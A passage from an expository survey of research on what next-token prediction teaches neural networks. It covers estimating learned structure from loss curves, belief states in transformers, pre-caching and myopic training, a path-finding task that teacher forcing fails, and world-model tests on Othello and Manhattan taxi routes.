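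Both quantities depend on the observer's computing power. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But no fast program can distinguish that output from true randomness without knowing the seed, the secret number that started the generator, so for an observer with limited time the output is almost all entropy.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A short rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the loss quickly reached its minimum, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss hardly fell, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity low. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicated much more structure.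 The three rules are equally short, and an observer with enough time could simulate any of them exactly.

More computing power can therefore reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, networks that directly predicted the final row picked up more structure as their computing budget grew, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, a network that wrote out the intermediate steps did better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because this network had learned the short rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, where more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

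A predictor may also need structure that the process behind the data does not contain. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The network saw only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, although the program never estimates anything. Measured epiplexity was highest when the researchers hid only part of the table, so that the network had to do both.

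### Estimating structure from a loss curve

No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use trained networks instead. Their simplest estimate comes from the loss curve. The batch-by-batch message described earlier, whose length is the sum of the losses, conveys both the data and the final network. If we subtract the bits needed for the same data with the final network already available, the remainder is an estimate of the information in the network:

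estimate = sum over training tokens of (loss when first seen − loss under the final network)

On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Here are three invented training runs, each with six batches of 1,000 tokens.

| Data | Loss on successive batches (bits per token) | Whole message (bits) | Same data with final network (bits) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
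| Rich structure | 11, 8, 6, 5, 4.5, 4 | 38,500 | 24,000 | 14,500 |
| Simple structure | 11, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 31,000 | 24,000 | 7,000 |
| Random | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 0 |

The first two runs both end at a loss of 4, but the estimate for the first is about twice as large. The final loss measures how unpredictable the data still are, while the area estimates how much the network had to learn to reach that loss.

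The area is only a rough guide. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it is not itself a bound, and a program of that length might not run within the time limit. The calculation also assumes single-pass training.

The estimate also depends on when the loss falls. If the loss in the invented example stayed at 11 for five batches and then fell to 4, the estimate would be 35,000 bits, even if the network ended up with the same simple rule as in the second run. A rule that gradient descent finds late can therefore look like a large amount of structure. Searching for the best training settings, as Finzi and colleagues do, should reduce this problem but may not remove it. They also use a more rigorous method, in which a second network learns from text that the first one generates. The area estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

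### Text, images and transfer to new tasks

Using the more rigorous method and equal computing budgets, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess game records and the least in CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99 per cent of it was random detail, such as exact pixel values. Even in text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the total. Text also had the most epiplexity and images the least in estimates for much larger datasets, which were based on published formulas for how loss falls with scale.

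This may explain why pretraining on text helps with so many other tasks, while pretraining on images usually helps with fewer. But the ranking partly depends on how researchers encode the data. Replacing pixels with tokens that stand for larger visual features raised the estimate for images considerably.

Chess provides a more controlled comparison because the same games can be written in two formats. One gives the moves and then the final board, which a network can work out by applying the moves. The other gives the final board first, so the network has to predict the moves that led to it. The board-first format had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, networks from the two formats solved chess puzzles equally well, but the board-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The structure that epiplexity measures may not be the only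 reason for this advantage, since the judging task also begins with a written board, as the board-first format does.

There is similar evidence from language models with 1.3 billion parameters. Favouring whichever kinds of text were producing the fastest fall in loss during training led to higher estimated epiplexity than ordinary sampling, and to better results on seven other tasks. But Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer to any particular task. It measures how much structure a network has learned, whatever that structure is about, and a network could learn a great deal about chess that is useless for translation.

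### Memorisation and generalisation during one training run

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, followed individual training runs and found that networks start to learn patterns before they fill up with stored passages. The capacity study found that networks begin to generalise once the data exceed their capacity, which could suggest the opposite order.

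The invented language has 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of five categories in a fixed order, plus a word from the sixth at the beginning or the end. Guessing uniformly among the 60 words gives a loss of 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits per sentence. A network that had learned the grammar perfectly but stored no sentences would have a loss of 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.9 bits, including 1 bit for the position of the word from the sixth category. If the loss on a training sentence falls below 20.9 bits, the network must have stored something about that sentence.

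Early in training, the loss on training sentences and on unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits in all three networks. The smallest network stayed close to that level for a million updates. In the largest, the loss on training sentences later fell well below that level while the loss on unseen ones rose, because the network had learned the grammar first and then lost some of it as it memorised the training sentences.

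In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues traced this change inside the network. The language had two categories of words, M and P, which were always followed by words from categories N and Q respectively. They created artificial words whose codes lay on a line between the centre of M and the centre of P. Within a few hundred updates, the network predicted N after artificial words near M and Q after those near P, although none had appeared in training. After much longer training, the largest network no longer predicted N even at the centre of M. It still mostly predicted the right category after real words, so what it had learned now applied only to codes close to those of words it had seen.

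The two studies can be reconciled because Morris and colleagues' result is about the amount of data, while Wang and colleagues' is about the order of events within a run. Morris and colleagues compared networks after long training on datasets of different sizes, so they could not tell whether a network that ended up memorising had generalised earlier. In both studies, networks with spare capacity ended up memorising when they trained on the same examples for long enough. Single-pass pretraining is more like the early part of these runs, before repetition makes memorising useful. But the networks were very small, and the categories in the invented languages can be found with simple word counts. Rules that are harder to find may be learned later, and in grokking experiments, networks fit their training examples long before they can predict new ones.

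## What a good predictor must keep track of, and how training builds it

Word counts were enough for Wang and colleagues' invented languages, but most text also depends on things that no single word reveals, such as what a character intends or who is winning a match. A reader has to infer these from everything so far. For simple sources, we can describe mathematically exactly what an ideal predictor has to infer. Gradient descent sometimes builds such a predictor, but it can also fail on tasks that look easy.

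### Belief states

A hidden-state source is always in one of several states, but an observer cannot see which one. At each step it produces a token and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model.

As an invented example, take a weather diary with one entry a day, "dry" or "wet". The weather is either settled or unsettled, but the diarist never writes down which. The entry is "dry" with probability 0.9 on a settled day and 0.3 on an unsettled one, and the weather stays in the same state until the next day with probability 0.8. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of each combination of today's entry and tomorrow's state:

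| Today's state | "dry", then settled | "dry", then unsettled | "wet", then settled | "wet", then unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Unsettled | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Someone who knows this table but sees only the diary cannot be certain of the state. The best they can do is to keep a probability for each state, and these probabilities make up the belief state. Bayes' rule updates it after every token x:

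new belief in state j = Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢ Tᵢₖ(x)

Here bᵢ is the old belief in state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. The denominator is the probability the observer gave x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state, and the first three entries are wet, wet and dry.

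1. After "wet", the numerator for settled is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.11, and for unsettled it is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.29. Dividing both by their sum, 0.40, gives beliefs of 0.275 and 0.725.
2. After the second "wet", the numerators are 0.275 × 0.08 + 0.725 × 0.14 = 0.124 and 0.275 × 0.02 + 0.725 × 0.56 = 0.412. The new beliefs are 0.231 and 0.769.
3. After "dry", the numerators are 0.231 × 0.72 + 0.769 × 0.06 = 0.212 and 0.231 × 0.18 + 0.769 × 0.24 = 0.226. The new beliefs are 0.484 and 0.516.

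The chance of "dry" on the fourth day is therefore 0.484 × 0.9 + 0.516 × 0.3 = 0.59. If the entries had come in the order dry, wet, wet, the chance would be 0.44, so a predictor that only counted wet days would lose accuracy. The belief state contains everything in the past entries that helps predict future ones.

A network trained on the diary has to learn both how the weather behaves and how to infer its current state from the entries. The inference can be more complicated, because the weather has only two states but the observer's belief about them can take infinitely many values.

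### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues offer this theory as a formal version of Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires a model of the process behind the text (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). They tested it on a source with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the new state's letter with probability 0.85 or each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

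A belief state for this source consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal belief in all three. Each token moves every point in the triangle according to a fixed rule. Applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a shape whose pattern recurs at smaller and smaller scales.

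Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the source's next token, then ran every possible sequence of up to ten tokens through it. For each sequence, they recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream at the final layer and calculated the true belief state. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to the three probabilities in the belief state. When they plotted these sums, the fractal appeared in fine detail. A weighted sum is too simple to do the Bayesian updating itself, so the network must have done it.

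Several checks supported this. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the loss fell. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the sequences and tested it on the other 80 per cent. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong sequences, the regression put every point near the centre, which shows that the method does not produce a fractal from unrelated data.

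For this source, however, the next-token probabilities determine the beliefs, so any accurate predictor must compute the same information to produce its output. A harder test uses pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Shai and colleagues describe a simple source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the next token is the random bit. An observer who sees "10" thinks the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token is 0 with probability 0.5. But the token after that is 0 with probability 1 if the observer saw "01" and 0.25 if the observer saw "10".

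They ran this kind of test with a source that produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that it did not yet need for its output.

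The regression could recover this information only from the combined activations of all the layers, not from any single layer. The researchers had expected the final layer to lose some of it, because that layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities. Combining layers also gives the regression more inputs, which makes a good fit easier.

This result is an experimental finding, and theory does not guarantee it for a transformer. A recurrent network, which carries a single running summary from one token to the next, must keep the whole belief state to predict as well as possible. A transformer can go back to earlier positions, so it could work out some distinctions later. The representation also does not have to be linear, although gradient descent found one that was. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, built by hand by another researcher, that solves the three-bit task perfectly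 without representing the belief states linearly.

These sources have at most five states and three tokens. For natural language, a full belief state would need far more numbers than the residual stream contains, so a language model could represent it only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also read the belief states without changing them, so the experiment does not show how the network uses them.

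### Facts that never affect the text

Many sources can produce the same text. Suppose settled weather in the diary comes with either an east or a west wind, and the wind never affects the entries or the later weather. A source that includes the wind has more hidden states but produces the same diary, so tracking the wind doesn't help a predictor.

An ideal predictor has to distinguish two preceding texts only if they lead to different probabilities for some future text. This limits the argument for world models, because training encourages a network to represent whatever affects what people write but doesn't require it to represent anything else.

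### How later tokens shape earlier activations

The loss at each position depends only on the prediction of the next token, yet the three-bit network kept information that was useful only later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces this to three parts of the gradient. Gwern's example, which begins "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she", can illustrate them. At the word "Janelle", recording that the person is probably a woman hardly helps the network predict the next word, "ate". Training could still teach the network to record it there.

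In direct learning, the loss on the next token trains the network to compute what helps predict that token. At "Janelle", for example, the network might compute that the name is the subject of a sentence and that a verb will probably follow.

In pre-caching, the loss at a later position changes what the network computes at an earlier one. When the network predicts "she", attention can bring in information from "Janelle". The gradient flows back along the same path and adjusts the weights so that the earlier activations become more useful for the later prediction.

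Circuit sharing happens because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. In some other sentences, the word after a name is "herself", so inferring the person's sex helps predict the very next word. Once the network has learned to infer sex in those sentences, the same weights can do it at "Janelle" too.

To separate these parts, let r be the activations at one position i and one layer. Let Lⱼ be the loss at position j, and let Lⱼ* be the same loss with r treated as a constant. The gradient ∇Lⱼ* then leaves out every effect of the weights that passes through r.

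direct learning = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-caching = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), over all positions j after i

circuit sharing = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, over all positions j

The activations r cannot affect predictions at earlier positions, so ∇Lⱼ and ∇Lⱼ* are equal at those positions. When we add the three parts, the starred terms cancel and leave Σ ∇Lⱼ, the whole gradient.

Rofin and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the gradient in two small tasks. In one, called Majority, each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten tokens all repeat the most common token in the first ten, with ties broken at random. Keeping track of the most common token doesn't help predict the first ten tokens, because they are random.

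In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often came straight after an A in the first half. One layer of the network can mark each token that follows an A, and the next layer can gather the marked tokens. The marks do not help predict the random tokens in the first half. Induction heads, which a later section covers, rely on a similar two-step mechanism.

Rofin and colleagues removed pre-caching by blocking the gradient from each loss to activations at earlier positions, a method Wu, Morris and Levine had introduced as myopic training. The network could still read those activations, but training no longer adjusted them for later use. The researchers removed circuit sharing between the two halves by giving each half its own weights. The table shows accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten runs.

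| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Without circuit sharing between halves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without pre-caching | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Without either | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Majority does not need pre-caching, because the network can count the tokens when it needs the answer. Conditioned Majority needs marks that are already in place, and without pre-caching, training does not push the network to make them. In both tasks, probes found the currently useless information least reliably in networks with neither signal, and restoring either one made it easier to find. Rofin and colleagues explain weak spots in a network's representation of an Othello board the same way, as the next section describes.

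### How much language models prepare for later tokens

Researchers can predict tokens several places ahead from a language model's activations. This could be because the model plans ahead, or because the information it uses to predict the next token is also useful for predicting later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls the second possibility breadcrumbs. If breadcrumbs are the full explanation, myopic training, which trains the computation at each position only to predict the next token, should not make the model's predictions worse.

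Their first experiment used a task in which computing values early helps with later outputs. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. It has to return x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. A two-layer network can do this easily if it computes each sine when the number arrives, although that sine can only help at later positions.

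Ordinary training produced networks that computed the sines in advance, even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time and so about 90 per cent of the sines were never needed. In that case, the error was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million weights) on 4.6 million short passages of web text.

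| Network | Held-out loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 nats with ordinary training and by 1.93 nats with myopic training, so about 94 per cent of the benefit did not require the network to prepare anything for later. To test whether preparation made the current prediction worse, the researchers trained a new network that took its activations for earlier positions from the ordinary network and so only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

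Larger models relied more on preparation. Wu and colleagues took Pythia models, which are openly available language models, and trained them further with either the ordinary or the myopic method. The gap in loss between the two methods grew with model size, from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of adapting to myopic training, because the models had been pretrained the ordinary way.

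Factors other than size also affect the gap. Rofin and colleagues trained much smaller networks on simple children's stories and found a larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. The data and training runs differed, so we cannot compare the two gaps directly. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of network, so simple syntax did not depend on pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the original story a passage came.

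Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. They removed one feature at a time from its activations and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features with an unusually large effect in either direction more often concerned code or the formal structure of text. The researchers then trained a simple predictor to infer tokens up to five places ahead from the activations. Features that mostly affected later tokens contributed less to this predictor than those that mostly affected the next one. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least for the kind of look-ahead that a simple predictor can detect.

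How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, on sequences from an artificial grammar, networks' early activations contained information mainly about the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, they also contained a lot of information about much later tokens, even in a network trained only on next-token prediction.

### A path-finding task that next-token training fails

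Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a simple task where next-token training does not teach a network to plan, even though planning would lower the loss. We might expect it to teach planning there if later losses can shape earlier activations.

The network receives a map in which several paths, or arms, lead out from one starting point. Suppose there are two, 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8. The input lists the links in random order, then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The only choice is between 3 and 5 at the first step, because every later point has just one link onward. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from the goal: 2 leads to 8, 5 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 5.

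Training goes wrong in the following way:

1. The network predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it is how language models normally train.
2. Once the network has seen 7 and 5, it can find the link that starts with 5 and copy the point at the other end, 2. The same trick gives 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.
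3. The network learns this trick quickly, and the loss on the later tokens falls almost to zero. Those tokens then provide almost no signal that could teach it to trace the path backwards.
4. Only the choice of the first step still has a substantial loss. To get it right, the network must combine several backward steps correctly, and getting some of them right earns nothing. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find one combination out of 100,000.
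5. The network ends up guessing the first step. It then follows the arm it has chosen to the end, whether or not that arm leads to the goal.

With two arms, guessing adds only one bit to the loss for the whole answer, however long the arms are. The loss can therefore be low even though the network is wrong about half the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. Most fitted the training answers perfectly, but their accuracy on new maps was close to one divided by the number of arms. Since the networks could not work out the first step on new maps, they must have memorised it for the training maps or found some other method that did not carry over. The researchers trained the smaller networks for up to 500 epochs to check whether they would generalise with longer training.

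The researchers confirmed the mechanism by starting the networks on a randomly chosen arm. The networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on the maps with the most arms. When the researchers supplied the correct first step, accuracy stayed high even on paths of length 40. These results also rule out a common explanation for planning failures, that small errors build up over a long answer.

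Two changes to the training showed that the network could solve the task. The first reversed the answer, so that the network started at the goal and took one easy step backward at a time. The second, called teacherless training, kept the original order but replaced the earlier answer tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol, so the network had to work out every token of the answer from the map alone. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, which had already undergone ordinary pretraining.

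| Arms | Points on each path, including the start | Ordinary (%) | Reversed (%) | Teacherless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

During teacherless training, the network learned the later points on the path first, as it would if it were working backwards from the goal. But the method was unreliable. A small transformer that had not been pretrained succeeded only on the easiest maps, and Mamba, a network with a different design, failed on all of them. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently, but accepts it as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

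This result is consistent with the theory of belief states, since an ideal predictor would choose the right first step and have a lower loss. The experiment shows that gradient descent may not reach that predictor, because an easier solution removes most of the signal that would have led to it. The easier solution also limits pre-caching. The gradient from later tokens can reach the first step, but it is very small once the network predicts those tokens well.

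It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it could affect fiction. An author may choose a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it, but a network reads those scenes first and can learn to predict the twist from them. It might then learn to resolve a plot without learning to plan one. In Sutskever's detective novel, by contrast, the clues come before the name, so the network only has to reason forwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test their idea on stories or try the map task on very large models. They note that a model that has already learned path-finding from worked examples might solve the map task.

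### Training on more than the next token

Teacherless training is one way to make a network predict several tokens ahead. The more common method, multi-token prediction, leaves the correct earlier tokens in the input and adds further predictions at each position. With a horizon of four, the network predicts each of the next four tokens, and training adds up the four losses. After training, developers can discard the parts that make the extra predictions and generate text one token at a time.

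Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, studied how multi-token prediction changes a network's activations. They trained small transformers to write routes through random graphs and street maps, then compared the activations at positions where the next step differed but the step after it was the same. A similarity of 1 would mean that the activations pointed in the same direction. On the street maps, the average similarity was 0.055 with next-token training and 0.264 when the network predicted two tokens at once. On the random graphs, it rose from 0.051 to 0.232.

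This suggests that multi-token prediction encourages a network to group pasts by what they lead to, as a belief state does. But it can also group pasts that should stay separate. Zhong and colleagues showed this with a very simple model that learned two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Next-token training strengthened only the steps in the data. Training on two tokens also strengthened A→D, a step that never occurred, because C and D both lead to E. The extra loss rewards the model for reaching the right destination even if a step along the way is impossible.

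Two proposals try to correct this by training the activations as well as the token predictions. One of them, *next-latent prediction*, trains the network to predict its next activations from its current activations and the next token. This has the same form as Bayes' rule for belief states, which computes the new belief from the old belief and the latest token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* presents a proof that such activations converge to belief states, and reports gains over ordinary training in planning and language modelling. The proof concerns where training converges, and the map task shows that gradient descent can settle on something else first.

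Zhong and colleagues instead kept multi-token prediction and added two penalties. One applies when the activations predicted for a later position differ from those the network actually computes there, and the other when the predicted activations differ from the network's code for the correct token. They then compared the network's activations on different routes that shared the same goal and next position. On the street maps, the similarity was 0.22 with next-token training, 0.32 with four-token prediction and 0.38 with the added penalties. An exact belief state would give a similarity of 1 if the goal and position were all that mattered for the rest of the route.

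## Tests for world models: Othello, street maps and planetary orbits

Board games, street maps and simulated orbits let researchers compare a network with a world whose true state they know. Researchers disagree about whether these experiments show that next-token prediction produces world models, partly because they apply different standards. The weaker standard requires that a probe can read the state from the network's activations, and that changing the state there changes the network's predictions to match. The stricter standard also requires the world model to be complete and transferable. It is complete if it treats all routes to the same state alike and distinguishes every pair of different states, and transferable if it helps the network with new tasks.

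### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly give the board position, because a disc can change colour many times after someone plays it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move from such lists alone. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the networks received no information about which squares were neighbours. One network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. In games kept out of training, the most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent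 of the time for the first network, 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one.

To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the probes' error rates at the best layer.

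| Network | Linear probe (%) | Two-layer probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Guessing that every square is empty gives an error rate of 47 per cent. The two-layer probe is complex enough to work out part of the board itself, but it did badly on the untrained network, even though that network's activations also contain traces of the moves. This suggests that the trained network, rather than the probe, had worked out most of the board.

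To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe read a different disc on one chosen square. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers partly restored the original board. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12. Another 1,000 boards could never arise in legal play, so the network could not have learned the right moves for them from games it had seen. On these boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

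They also edited one square at a time to find which squares affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, these were mostly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect from a network that predicts what a good player will do. By the weaker standard, the network trained on random games has a model of the board.

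### "Mine" and "theirs"

Because the linear probe performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear representation in the same network. It encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it is black or white.

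For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the four combinations of m and t are equally common, the best prediction of colour from a weighted sum of m and t is zero, which is no better than guessing. A two-layer probe can recover the colour because it can compute the product.

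The error rates fit this explanation. Whether a square is occupied is easy to read, because it depends only on whether the square has appeared in the list of moves. On average, 47 per cent of squares are occupied, so a probe that always got occupancy right but guessed the colour would be wrong on half of those, or about 23.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probe's error rate on the network trained on random games was between 20.4 and 23.1 per cent at every layer. The editing experiment had already shown that the network uses a representation of the board, and the later finding changed the account of how that representation is stored. The later finding also shows that a probe can fail because researchers have described the state differently from the way the network represents it.

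### A collection of local rules

A network may represent the board without using a general rule to compute it. In a 2024 post, jylin04 (a pseudonym) and three co-authors found that an Othello network's computations amounted to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules, rather than a coherent world model (cited in Vafa, Chang and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025).

To give an invented example, one such rule might make D3 a legal move whenever D3 is empty, D4 is "theirs" and D5 is "mine". There are 960 such patterns on an Othello board, counting every playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. A network that had learned all 960 and tracked the board correctly would find every legal move, so on any Othello board it would behave the same as a network with one general rule.

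A network that uses local rules can therefore meet the weaker standard, because the rules can read from a representation of the board and update it. Local rules make the stricter standard harder to meet. A network could lack a few rarely needed patterns and still choose legal moves in almost every test game. Unlike the general rule, a list of patterns for 60 squares would also not extend to a larger board.

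According to the compression argument, a model should learn rules that are shorter than stored games. A set of 960 patterns is far shorter than 20 million games but still longer than the general rule, so this evidence only partly supports the argument.

### Squares that do not affect the next move

Some discs have no effect on which moves are legal now, although they may matter later. Rofin and colleagues trained another transformer on random Othello games and found that linear probes read the squares holding these discs less accurately than squares that affected the next move. The gap was larger in deeper layers.

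They traced the difference to the three parts of the gradient described in the previous section. After training the network, they repeated the run with the same starting weights and order of data. At each batch, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation of each square, then added up the results. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for these totals, in arbitrary units. A positive number means that part of the gradient helped to build the representation.

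| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning helped the network represent squares that affected the next move, but it had no clear effect on the others. The network learned those mainly through circuit sharing, because a square that is irrelevant now is relevant in other positions. Pre-caching contributed less. This explains why the network represents the whole board, but some of it poorly. An experiment that tests only the next move would tend to miss the poorly represented squares, because they don't affect that move.

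### Learning Manhattan from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed tests for completeness and applied them to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One dataset contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

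The networks did very well on journeys that were not in the training data. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Almost every next turn the networks predicted was legal, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations.

However, legal next turns are weak evidence that a model has a complete map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, all seven stay open for most of the game. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 therefore predicts legal moves in over 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

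In two tests designed to look further ahead, a turn counted as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1 per cent.

- The compression test takes two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after the first route and checked whether it also allowed them after the second. A single disagreement gave the pair a score of zero.
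- The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states. The researchers listed continuations of up to five turns that were legal from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the network allowed only after the first route. Precision starts from the continuations that the network allowed only after the first route, and is the share of them that really were legal from the first state alone.

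| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it was inconsistent on half of the pairs of routes that led to the same state. Its compression score was 1.00 when the researchers compared only the next turn, so the inconsistencies appeared only in later turns.

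The compression test is strict. If the network treated just 2.3 per cent of continuations differently after the two routes in a pair, and these inconsistencies were spread evenly over all pairs, half of the pairs would fail. But Vafa and colleagues report that the number of sampled continuations made little difference to the scores. If the inconsistencies were rare and evenly spread, taking fewer samples would have raised the scores considerably, so they were probably concentrated in certain pairs of routes.

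The low distinction scores of the networks trained on shortest paths are harder to interpret. Their training data almost never include a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so an ideal predictor of those data would give such turns a probability near zero. On the test, this would count as a failure to recognise legal streets. Random walks contain many more kinds of legal turn, so training on them is a fairer test of whether a network can learn the map from prediction.

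*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, but making the layers wider hardly helped. The network that Vafa and colleagues tested on shortest paths had 12 layers, compared with 48 in the later study.

### The recovered map and the detours

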